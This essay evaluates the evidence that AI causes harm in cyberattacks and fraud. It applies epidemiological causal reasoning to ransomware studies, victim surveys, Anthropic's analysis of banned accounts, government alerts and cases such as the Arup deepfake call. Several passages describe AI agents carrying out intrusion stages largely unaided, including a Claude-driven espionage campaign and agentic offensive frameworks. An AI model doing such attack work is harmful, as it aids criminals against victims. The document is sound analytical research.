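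Evidence of the kind Hill called "experiment" can support a causal claim before anyone knows the mechanism. Workers at a nickel refinery in South Wales had far more lung and nasal cancer than expected. The refinery changed its processes in 1923, and men who joined later had no excess of either cancer. Hill accepted this as proof of a hazard even though nobody had identified the substance responsible.

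Hill ended the lecture by saying that scientists should judge evidence without regard to the consequences, but that in practice some actions need more evidence than others. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because a mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. Very strong evidence would be needed to make people give up cigarettes or burn a household fuel they disliked.

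### Comparing the periods before and after a release

An interrupted time series estimates the counterfactual from past data. Analysts record the harm over a long period before an AI system's release, fit the trend and any seasonal pattern, and project both forward. The gap between the projection and the actual figures is the estimated effect. In the invented country, reports had been steady at about 1,000 a year, so the projection is 1,000 and the estimated effect is 500 extra reports.

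The design assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, but the new reporting law came into force then, so the 500 includes its effect. Analysts could reduce this problem by counting something the law cannot change, such as hospital closures.

People may also anticipate a release. If criminals postponed attacks until the new agents arrived, the figures before the release would be too low and the jump would overstate AI's effect. If companies strengthened their defences in advance, the jump would understate it. If adoption is gradual, there may be no visible break.

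### Comparing places with staggered access

A difference-in-differences design adds a comparison group. Suppose another neighbour of the invented country passed the same reporting law in the same year, but AI companies released their agents there a year later. Reports in the neighbour rose from 800 to 1,000. The analyst subtracts this increase of 200 from the invented country's increase of 500 and attributes the remaining 300 to AI.

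This assumes that the two countries would have followed parallel trends without AI, and the answer depends on whether the trends are parallel in numbers or in percentages. A law that raises the share of attacks victims report should have a similar percentage effect in both countries. The neighbour's reports rose by 25%, so the home total would have reached 1,250 without AI. The other 250 reports would be due to AI, the same figure as in the earlier calculation where AI and the law both contributed.

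*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the staggered release of an AI writing tool on the petition website Change.org. The tool fully launched in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia had it. The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and used about 362,000 of them for the main comparison. They checked that petitions in Australia and the other three countries had followed parallel trends before the tool appeared, and left out the months when the company was testing it on some users.

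Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110 words, and raised its reading level by about 1.5 school grades. Petitions also became more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. This is evidence against a large improvement, but it is compatible with no change or a moderate decline.

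The researchers measured access to the tool because they could not reliably tell which individual petitions AI had written. They estimated that AI had produced more than half of the petitions written with access. It would have been true to say that AI was involved in most of these petitions, but the claim that it made them more successful had no support.

They could not use the same method for the number of people writing petitions, because that number had followed different trends across the countries before the tool arrived. They forecast it from earlier data instead. The actual number was 354 below the forecast, well within the forecast's margin of error.

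An event that affects only one place can still distort the comparison. Australia held a referendum on 14 October 2023, early in the eleven weeks, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about. The main results held when the researchers looked only at petitions on non-civic topics, and when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

With ransomware, the comparison country may also be exposed to AI. Criminals who have AI agents can attack a country where the agents are not on sale, and criminals without access to them can switch to an open model. Either would raise attacks in the comparison country, shrink the difference between the two countries and make AI look less harmful than it is.

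### Comparing degrees of use

If AI causes a harm, more use should usually bring more harm. Analysts can rank groups by how much they use AI, compare the harm in each, and check whether the same differences existed before AI arrived. This comparison can mislead because heavy users differ from light users in other ways.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used a version of this design to study jobs. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI (how many of their tasks AI could help with) and divided them into five groups. The data came from the American payroll company ADP and covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was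 therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

Young workers' employment growth dropped sharply between the third and fourth of the five exposure groups, rather than falling steadily as exposure rose. Compared with the least exposed group, growth was 4 percentage points higher in the second group, 1 point lower in the third, 15 lower in the fourth and 18 lower in the fifth. Young workers lost ground in occupations where AI mostly did tasks in place of people, but not in those where it mostly helped them. This difference is the study's best evidence for AI's role, since a general downturn would not obviously produce it.

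In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued that rising interest rates could explain an earlier version of the findings. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and the US Federal Reserve began raising rates that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed group were in information, finance and professional services, which the economists considered especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Anticipation of AI might explain a fall in hiring before companies had installed AI tools, but hardly one that began before ChatGPT's release.

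They also argued that a hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year with no hiring and no dismissals shrinks the group aged 22 to 25 by 25%, because a quarter of its members turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older groups stay level as younger workers age into them. This explains why a freeze shrinks the youngest group most, but another cause must explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations.

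Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several candidates by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects:

| Held constant across occupations | Young workers' employment growth, most exposed group minus least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with college degrees | −9.1 points |
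| All three | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates hardly changed the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates levelled off and began to fall. But the researchers acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

Controlling for education halved the estimate. If the pandemic damaged the training of recent graduates, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is closer to the true effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it hides some of AI's effect. With all three factors controlled for, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

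The history of the gap is also mixed evidence. Employment in exposed occupations surged during the pandemic and began to decline before ChatGPT's release. By November 2022 it had only returned to its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen well below that. A government survey for 2022–2024 showed a gap of only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data for a similar period.

Other studies have found different results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure to AI was associated with higher employment across whole sectors. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of young workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have begun earlier.

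Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their findings as causal estimates. The gap is small by Cornfield's standard, so a modest confounder could produce much of it. Better evidence would come from companies that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring. If young workers fared as badly at companies without AI, the causal claim would be doubtful, unless those companies had stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. Comparing companies that chose AI with those that did not would be less informative, because the two groups may have had different staffing plans.

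### Tracing single incidents

Investigators can also reconstruct individual attacks. They combine the AI provider's record of prompts and answers, the victim's system logs and any files seized from the attacker into a timeline. At each step, they ask what the AI system did and whether the attacker could have managed without it. If a gang spent weeks trying to enter a network and succeeded an hour after an AI agent found a flaw, the logs are good evidence that AI mattered. A gang that used AI only to translate its ransom note would probably have attacked anyway.

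A collection of traced incidents often lacks a denominator, the total to compare them with. Suppose that attackers used AI in 60 of 100 successful break-ins. If they also used it in 60 of 100 failed attempts, it did not improve their chances, although it may have let them make more attempts. Similarly, in Doll and Hill's data, 99.7% of the men with lung cancer had smoked, but so had 95.8% of the control patients, and only the difference between those figures was evidence of a cause. To apply their method to ransomware, investigators would need records of the tools used in failed attacks, which victims seldom have.

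The records must also exist before anyone asks for them. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues that organisations put most AI systems to use without recording the data needed to estimate what would have happened without them, and that this evidence is then permanently lost. The paper imagines two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system with the same 94% accuracy. One can work out what the system contributed because it introduced the system in a random order and logged when doctors overruled it, while the other has only the accuracy figure.

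### Why crime is harder to study than disease

Doll and Hill depended on people's cooperation to study smoking. None of the patients they approached refused an interview, and tens of thousands of doctors described their smoking habits. By contrast, investigators of AI-enabled crime often don't know who was exposed to AI or how much harm followed, because criminals hide their tools and many victims keep the attack secret.

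Attackers also adapt to what investigators and providers do. A banned gang can switch models, so AI may still have made a difference even if ransomware continues at the same rate after a ban. Hill's "experiment" viewpoint is therefore much less useful for refuting a causal claim. Defenders adapt too, which can hide AI's effect on the yearly total.

The best data on how much attackers use AI belong to AI companies, which decide what to publish and have a commercial interest in the findings. Each company sees only its own customers. An attacker who uses models from several companies leaves only part of the record with each, and one who runs an open model leaves no provider records. Banned accounts are also a biased sample, because they exclude attackers who avoided detection.

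New models also replace old ones within months, so a careful estimate may describe a tool that attackers have already abandoned. Cigarettes changed slowly enough that smoking habits recorded in 1951 remained informative for years. But cybercrime researchers can look for effects sooner than epidemiologists could, because lung cancer appeared 20 to 50 years after people began to smoke, while a gang can use a new tool within days. If one country gets access to a tool a few weeks before another, that delay could be long enough to detect a large effect.

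## What the evidence shows about AI and cyberattacks

Academics, security companies, AI companies and government agencies have all published evidence about AI in cyberattacks. Very little of it compares attackers who had AI with similar attackers who did not, so most of it can support a claim that AI was involved but not that it caused the harm. The evidence of involvement also varies widely in quality, and one of the most striking figures of 2025 was among the weakest.

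### Classifying attacks by gang

In an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks to criminals who used AI. Two of the four researchers worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

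The researchers had records of 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024. They listed eight gangs as users of AI, and the attacks by those gangs add up to exactly 2,272, or 80.83% of the total. The researchers therefore counted every attack by a listed gang as an AI attack, even if no one had found signs of AI in it. If one member of a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of that gang's attacks in both years would have counted.

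The share depends entirely on which gangs are on the list. Two gangs, LockBit and RansomHub, account for 60% of the 2,272 attacks, and without them the share falls to 32%. For Akira, a gang with 314 attacks, the researchers cited an article with "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, which is a prediction about a later year. The security company Check Point had described another gang on the list, FunkSec, as powered by AI. If FunkSec had been the only gang that used AI, the share would have been 2.6%.

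The summary also went further than the data. In the body of the paper, the researchers attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the summary they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". This turned a claim that gangs used AI into a claim that AI caused their attacks.

Several news outlets repeated the figure before specialists looked at it closely. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described almost every major gang as using AI, which was untrue, and gave no evidence. The paper also described Emotet as driven by AI, although that malware had disappeared years earlier. Marcus Hutchins, who helped to stop the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, laughed at the title and harder at the methodology. The paper lists WannaCry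 as an AI-powered attack, although WannaCry spread by ordinary automation.

Later in 2025, MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and posted a note that an update was coming. Siegel replied to critics that the main points were that criminals' use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Use may well have been increasing, but the 80.83% figure is not evidence of that, because showing an increase takes at least two measurements and the paper has one. Safe Security's part in the work does not make the figure wrong, but the classification erred in the direction that suits a company selling protection, and the paper ended by recommending AI-powered risk management.

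### Asking the victims

In a survey from Semperis (2026), a company that sells cyber resilience and crisis response, 84% of ransomware victims said that attackers had used AI. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* that the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

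The CBS News headline links AI to 84% of attacks, but the survey counted victims. The two percentages can differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them noticed AI in one of the three, then 84% of the victims would have encountered AI, but it would have featured in only 84 of the 300 attacks, or 28%.

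People also differ in what they count as using AI. One respondent may mean a well-written email, another malicious code, and another an agent that carried out the break-in. In the same survey, 44% of victims reported that attackers had exploited the victims' AI systems, which is a different problem from attackers using AI.

The victim of a cyberattack can find out when the intruder got in, which messages employees received, which files disappeared and how much the interruption cost, but rarely sees how the attacker worked. A fluent email may come from a language model, a criminal who writes well or a template bought from another gang. Code found on a server seldom comes with reliable information about who or what wrote it. Most victims who blame AI are therefore inferring that it is the best explanation, usually without much time to consider others.

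Victims are in an even worse position to judge whether AI made a difference. In a survey by the email security company Proofpoint, 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said that AI had made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*), but they could not observe how the same attack would have gone without AI.

Proofpoint also asked why the attack got past existing defences, and 40% answered that the first message looked too legitimate to raise suspicion. This is some evidence that AI was involved, because scam messages used to contain clumsy phrasing and mismatched logos. But everyone in the sample had fallen for an attack, and successful messages tend to be convincing in any year. Respondents may also find it easier to blame the attacker's technology than their own preparations, although a quarter did mention gaps or mistakes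 in their security settings. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, concluded that AI has not fundamentally changed ransomware but has improved the attacks that lead to it.

Darktrace, which also sells security software, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats. All three surveys measure what security staff believe, so their agreement adds little evidence. They make it likely that AI is common in ransomware attacks but don't establish how common.

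### Examining the malware

*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed 405 malware samples with links to AI. The team found that only 12, about 3%, had reached production endpoints, the computers that organisations use in their everyday work.

This is consistent with the survey of victims. In the survey, 84% of victims believed they had encountered AI, whereas the 3% is the share of AI-linked malware that reached any victim. If each of the 12 successful programs had infected a thousand organisations, AI malware could have been behind many attacks even though nearly all of it never reached a victim.

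On its own, Unit 42's 3% figure also can't show whether AI malware does better, worse or equally well compared with malware that people wrote without AI. That would require the same figure for ordinary malware, which could also be low because criminals abandon a lot of it and researchers write some only as a demonstration. Harm could also grow even if the success rate stayed the same. If AI lets criminals produce twice as many programs and 3% still get through, the number that get through doubles.

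The analysis gives much better evidence than the surveys do that AI-linked malware has reached real victims, at least in 12 cases. It also counts against the idea that AI-written malware was already overwhelming defences by the summer of 2026. But criminals can also use AI to write emails or direct a break-in, which may leave no unusual program behind.

### What an AI company can see

AI companies have the information that victims lack, because they can read what attackers asked their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, had banned for using Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned, chosen because their records were detailed enough to classify with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

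Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. These figures describe requests, so they don't show how many of the tools worked or were used against a victim.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the attacker's apparent profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that an attacker who had built working malware would still get a substantial score without a known victim. They note that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

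The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

If Anthropic banned 100 low-risk accounts in each half, a 33% share at medium risk or higher means about 50 such accounts, and a 56% share means about 128. If attackers had not changed, the company would have had to become about two and a half times as good at catching the more dangerous ones, with no improvement at catching the rest. That is a large change for one year, so better detection probably explains only part of the increase, although concentrating on dangerous attackers could have produced some of that improvement.

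Other figures in the study changed less. The typical attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while some requests that make sense only inside a victim's network rose by 6% to 9%. Better detection of intruders could also produce this pattern. Claude also improved during the year, which could have raised the part of the score that measures the model's contribution even if the same people made the same requests.

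The study is strong evidence that attackers use AI and that some of them used Claude, but it is weak evidence about trends. Guru and colleagues report as a main finding that a growing number of attackers use AI. However, the accounts they studied were chosen for their detailed records, so the sample cannot show whether that number is growing. The study also cannot show what the attackers would have done if Claude had refused them, since other models were available.

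One case in the data comes closer to supporting a causal claim. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an intrusion by itself and decide what to do next. They compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the highest possible risk score, 100. Yet they used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign stood out because the attackers had handed over so much of the work to the AI agent. The logs therefore support both the involvement claim and the claim that a particular provider's model contributed. It is harder to say whether spies capable of building such a system would have broken into the same targets by hand, perhaps more slowly.

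### Attacks that investigators reconstructed

In the 3AM ransomware attack, an AI agent seemed to work alongside a human operator, which the security company Bitdefender had not seen in any earlier investigation. The attackers broke into a group of schools in the United Kingdom and used the connections they set up there to reach other schools. Baciu and colleagues inferred the agent's role from the attackers' behaviour.

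The main clue that the attackers used AI was timing. In all nine retries that investigators examined, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds after a command failed. Complete rewrites came as fast as small corrections, although a person would normally need longer for a rewrite. New tasks began only after several minutes, as one would expect if a person chose each step and a model handled the errors. The attackers also made mistakes typical of writing commands from memory without checking the manual, as language models often do.

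This is a good inference to the best explanation, because the evidence would be surprising if a person had typed everything. Someone with a set of prepared alternatives could have worked as quickly, but prepared commands would probably have contained fewer basic mistakes. The investigators could not examine the attackers' computer, so they do not know which model it was, where it ran, or whether a person was copying its answers by hand. An ordinary victim's answer to a survey deserves less confidence, since even specialists with detailed records could not settle these questions.

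The case is weaker evidence that AI caused the harm. None of the attackers' tools were new. Apart from the program that locked the files, the attackers used legitimate software, most of it already on the schools' computers. Bitdefender had earlier found that 84% of serious attacks involved built-in tools of this kind. Human operators had therefore been doing similar work for years, and the agent may mainly have saved time. An analyst who looked only for AI-written malware would have missed this attack.

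Some attackers now give AI very little direction. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, based on an account by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the agent had found a weakness and exploited it. This is stronger evidence that AI caused the harm than the 3AM case is, at least if the attacker lacked the skill to do the work alone. But a skilled attacker may also give vague instructions to save effort.

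In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. BlackFog, a security company, described the attack as potentially the largest crypto hack in history. The loss is a serious harm, but we cannot tell from its size whether AI contributed.

In the Semperis survey, 44% of victims reported that attackers had exploited one of the victim's own AI systems. In these cases, the causal question becomes what the same attackers would have achieved if the victim had not deployed the system. If they had another way in, they might have achieved nearly as much. If the system gave them access they could not otherwise get, AI was a necessary part of the attack, even if the attackers hardly used any AI themselves.

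The choice of measure also depends on how AI is involved in the attack. If a company's own AI tool has wide permissions, limiting what the tool may do would protect the company, but restricting criminals' access to AI models would not.

### What the security agencies reported

Government agencies see incidents across many organisations and have less to sell than security companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises on cyber defence and helps with serious incidents. On 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by three NCSC officials (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September.

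They attributed it to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Developers had made them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to test them. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, with effects ranging from outages to attackers gaining control of systems. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that attackers reportedly used one of the frameworks to compromise the European Commission in October.

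According to the officials, the change was that attackers could work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and are cheap to run at scale. Attackers combine them with capable open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

The officials qualified the warning in three ways. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. The attacks were "noisy", meaning fairly easy to detect, though future frameworks might be stealthier. Organisations could have prevented "nearly everything" the agency had seen by following standard security practice.

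The officials also described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". This need not be a contradiction, because the frameworks could let attackers hit more targets in the same time without letting them breach any they could not breach before.

The marked rise, like CrowdStrike's count of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", may partly reflect existing attackers changing tools. Defenders may also be detecting a larger share of attacks, because noisy attacks are easy to notice and defenders look harder for a tool once it is well known. The phrase "marked rise" also doesn't show how many organisations became victims.

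Three weeks earlier, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software companies were finding many more flaws with AI but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them. The two statements are compatible if attackers were using AI to exploit old weaknesses that organisations had left open, rather than the newly discovered ones. In mid-November Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, described the activity as fast and large in scale but low in sophistication, and called it the "new normal" for background activity on the internet. Much background activity consists of failed attempts.

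Other governments published similar warnings. The American agency CISA issued an alert on 30 November. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the agency said the frameworks do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for, but let them work faster and target more organisations. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) mentions comparable alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. The agreement between these agencies is some evidence that the warnings are right, because each agency hears from different victims. It is weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, because security agencies in allied countries exchange information and read one another's alerts.

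The NCSC's remark about standard practice is evidence that fixing known weaknesses would reduce the harm, whether a person or an AI agent carries out the attack. But it doesn't show that AI played no part in causing the harm. If an old weakness had gone unnoticed for years until an agent found it in minutes, removing either the weakness or the agent would have prevented the attack.

### Speed, cost and the number of victims

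Different kinds of evidence support the claim that AI makes attacks faster: the timings in the 3AM case, the 90 minutes in Argentina and the reports from several governments. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a summary of research published around a security conference in August, reports that attackers in some studies moved from the first computer they entered to others in under 30 minutes. That figure alone cannot show that AI made the attacks faster, because skilled humans can also be fast.

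The evidence on cost is weaker. The NCSC considers the attacks cheap, and software that works unattended very probably saves labour, but estimates of what a gang spends per victim with and without AI would be much more informative.

On the number of victims, it helps to take separately the four things that AI could change:

| What AI could change | Best evidence that it has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
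| Number of attackers | CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents | How many would have attacked anyway |
| Number of attempts | The NCSC and CISA both describe more activity | A count that uses the same definitions before and after September 2026 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | The agent in Argentina found a way in with little guidance | Failed attempts, with and without AI |
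| Damage from each success | British incidents ranged from outages to loss of control | The damage in similar attacks without AI |

Counting outages would not fill these gaps. Johnson notes that widespread installation of fixes for flaws found by AI appears partly responsible for some outages in the United States. Blaming attackers for every outage would overstate the harm from attacks, although AI would still have played a part in the outages linked to those fixes.

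Tests of AI systems cannot supply the missing numbers either. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this a significant step up in capability. The result is a good reason to expect more capable attacks, but it does not show that attackers had used either model.

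How many more victims faster attacks lead to depends on what was limiting the attackers. Suppose that 10,000 organisations have an exploitable weakness, and that criminal gangs have enough staff to break into 1,000 of them a year. If AI agents halve the work for each break-in, the same gangs could break into 2,000. But if only 1,100 organisations have such a weakness, the agents can add at most 100 victims. Gangs may also run short of people to negotiate ransoms or launder the payments, in which case faster break-ins would help them less.

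Horne's warning that organisations had tolerated weaknesses for far too long and the NCSC's finding that attackers are succeeding with familiar methods both suggest that there are many targets. AI had therefore probably increased the number of victims by late 2026, at least in the countries that reported the new activity. The increase could be anywhere from slight to substantial. By contrast, the evidence that attackers use AI is strong enough to treat as settled, and the evidence that it makes them faster is nearly as strong.

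## What the evidence shows about AI in fraud and misinformation

Banks and governments count the money people lose to fraud, but they rarely know whether the fraudster used AI. With political misinformation, researchers can often tell that AI made a video or voice recording, but they have a much harder time finding out whether it changed anyone's beliefs or vote.

### What the official fraud figures count

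In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives reported losses of $20.9 billion for 2025, about 85% of them from fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps its own database of fraud reports, and its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives losses of $15.9 billion for the same year. The two totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to IC3. In the United Kingdom, the banks' trade body, UK Finance, collects data from its members, and its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives losses of £1.28 billion.

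| Body | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | How it records AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | Labels complaints that mention AI, starting in 2025 |
| FTC | Over $12 billion | $15.9 billion | No AI total among the trends it described to Congress |
| UK Finance | £1.23 billion | £1.28 billion | No AI category |

The FBI applied its "AI related" label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. A complaint gets the label if it refers to AI, so the figures depend on what victims mention. Someone who spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot, believing it was a person, has no reason to mention AI.

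The label can also cover cases in which the criminals used no AI. *The AI Deception Machine*, Winters's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee, describes fraudsters who attract investors by promising that an AI system will trade cryptocurrency for them. A complaint about such a scheme would mention AI even if the fraudsters wrote every message themselves. The effect on the total could be large, because investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million.

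The FBI reports that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between this total and the losses linked to AI is not evidence for it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scams involved no AI.

Estimates of AI use in ransomware attacks depend heavily on what victims are asked. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, whereas 84% of the victims in the Semperis survey said their attackers had used it. The survey asked about AI directly, while people filing a complaint may not have thought to mention it.

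Advocates have already used the FBI's label to produce larger estimates. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's total for unreported crime and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Its estimate of all losses is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, and multiplying the $893 million under the FBI's AI label by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The federation therefore seems to have assumed that every complaint mentioning AI was a case of AI-enabled fraud, and that victims report such cases as often as any others. It also describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the losses, but the FBI's label overlaps with its crime types, so the money is already in the total.

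### Rival explanations for the rise in fraud

Winters, who works for the same federation, told the senators that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available at the end of 2023. The testimony cites FBI figures of $3.5 billion in 2019, $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. Each two-year increase was larger in dollars than the one before, but percentage growth slowed from 97% to 81% to 67%. If fraud was growing by a steady percentage before generative AI, the later figures show no acceleration, though AI may still have contributed to the losses.

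Increased reporting is another possible explanation for the rising totals. Research cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so a modest change in willingness to report could move the totals a lot. But complaints to the FBI rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while losses rose fivefold. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,699. More reporting could explain that increase only if the additional complaints came mostly from people who had lost large sums. The FTC also found that its own total rose mainly because of a sharp increase in reported losses of $100,000 or more.

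Organised crime is a stronger rival explanation. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI. The bureau attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. These enterprises can grow by trafficking more workers, though AI may help them translate messages or keep more conversations going.

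Changes in how criminals reach victims and collect money matter too. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) identifies social media as one route that has grown sharply. British banks offer Faster Payments, which moves money almost immediately and leaves little time to stop a fraudulent transfer. In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Faster Payments carried 83% of the losses from this fraud in 2020 and 80% in 2025, so it helps to explain why the fraud is possible but not why losses have risen since 2020.

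The British data also allow a rough test of the claim that AI is driving fraud. Cloned voices and faked videos should be most useful to criminals who impersonate somebody the victim trusts. Losses to those scams have fallen by about half or more since 2022, the last year before chatbots became widely popular:

| Type of scam | Losses in 2022 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a chief executive | £13.4 million | £5.6 million |
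| Impersonating the police or a bank | £109.8 million | £55.5 million |
| Selling goods that never arrive | £67.0 million | £118.1 million |
| Fake investments | £114.1 million | £221.5 million |
| Romance | £31.3 million | £39.2 million |

UK Finance credits the fall in police and bank impersonation to public campaigns and to warnings shown to customers as they make payments. Without AI, losses might have fallen further. In the United States, losses to criminals posing as government officials doubled from $394 million in 2023 to $798 million in 2025. Criminals had much the same AI tools in both countries, so something else, such as the banks' defences, must explain most of the difference.

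The growth in investment and romance scams is consistent both with chatbots helping criminals build trust over weeks of conversation and with the expansion of the scam centres, which specialise in these scams. The timing is also uncertain, because victims can take years to discover an investment scam, and some losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began much earlier.

Some press coverage claims much more than these data support. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that two-thirds of push payment cases began online, "reflecting scammers using AI". A scam that begins online need not involve AI, and the share of cases that began online fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025.

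### The Arup deepfake call

Individual cases can be much clearer than the totals. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London engineering firm, transferred HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to criminals after a video call with people who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues.

The Hong Kong government reported that the fraud began with a phishing email. The employee was suspicious at first but set the doubts aside, according to Fortune (2024). Police told reporters that everyone else on the call was fake. A senior officer quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) explained that the criminals had found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and copied them using deepfake technology, which imitates a real person's face or voice. The criminals had recorded the video beforehand, so nobody on the screen could answer a question.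 China Daily (2024) reports that they ended the meeting after giving their instructions and sent further payment orders by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers before discovering the fraud.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, stressed that the criminals had not broken into any of the company's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, he suggests calling the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering".

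This is strong evidence that AI was involved and reasonably good evidence that it made a difference. The employee doubted the email but paid after the call, and no genuine recording existed of the executives giving these instructions. The criminals might have succeeded another way. Email scams against businesses cost Americans about $2.7 billion in 2022, before convincing fake video calls were common, and the scammers usually needed only a plausible message or a hacked account.

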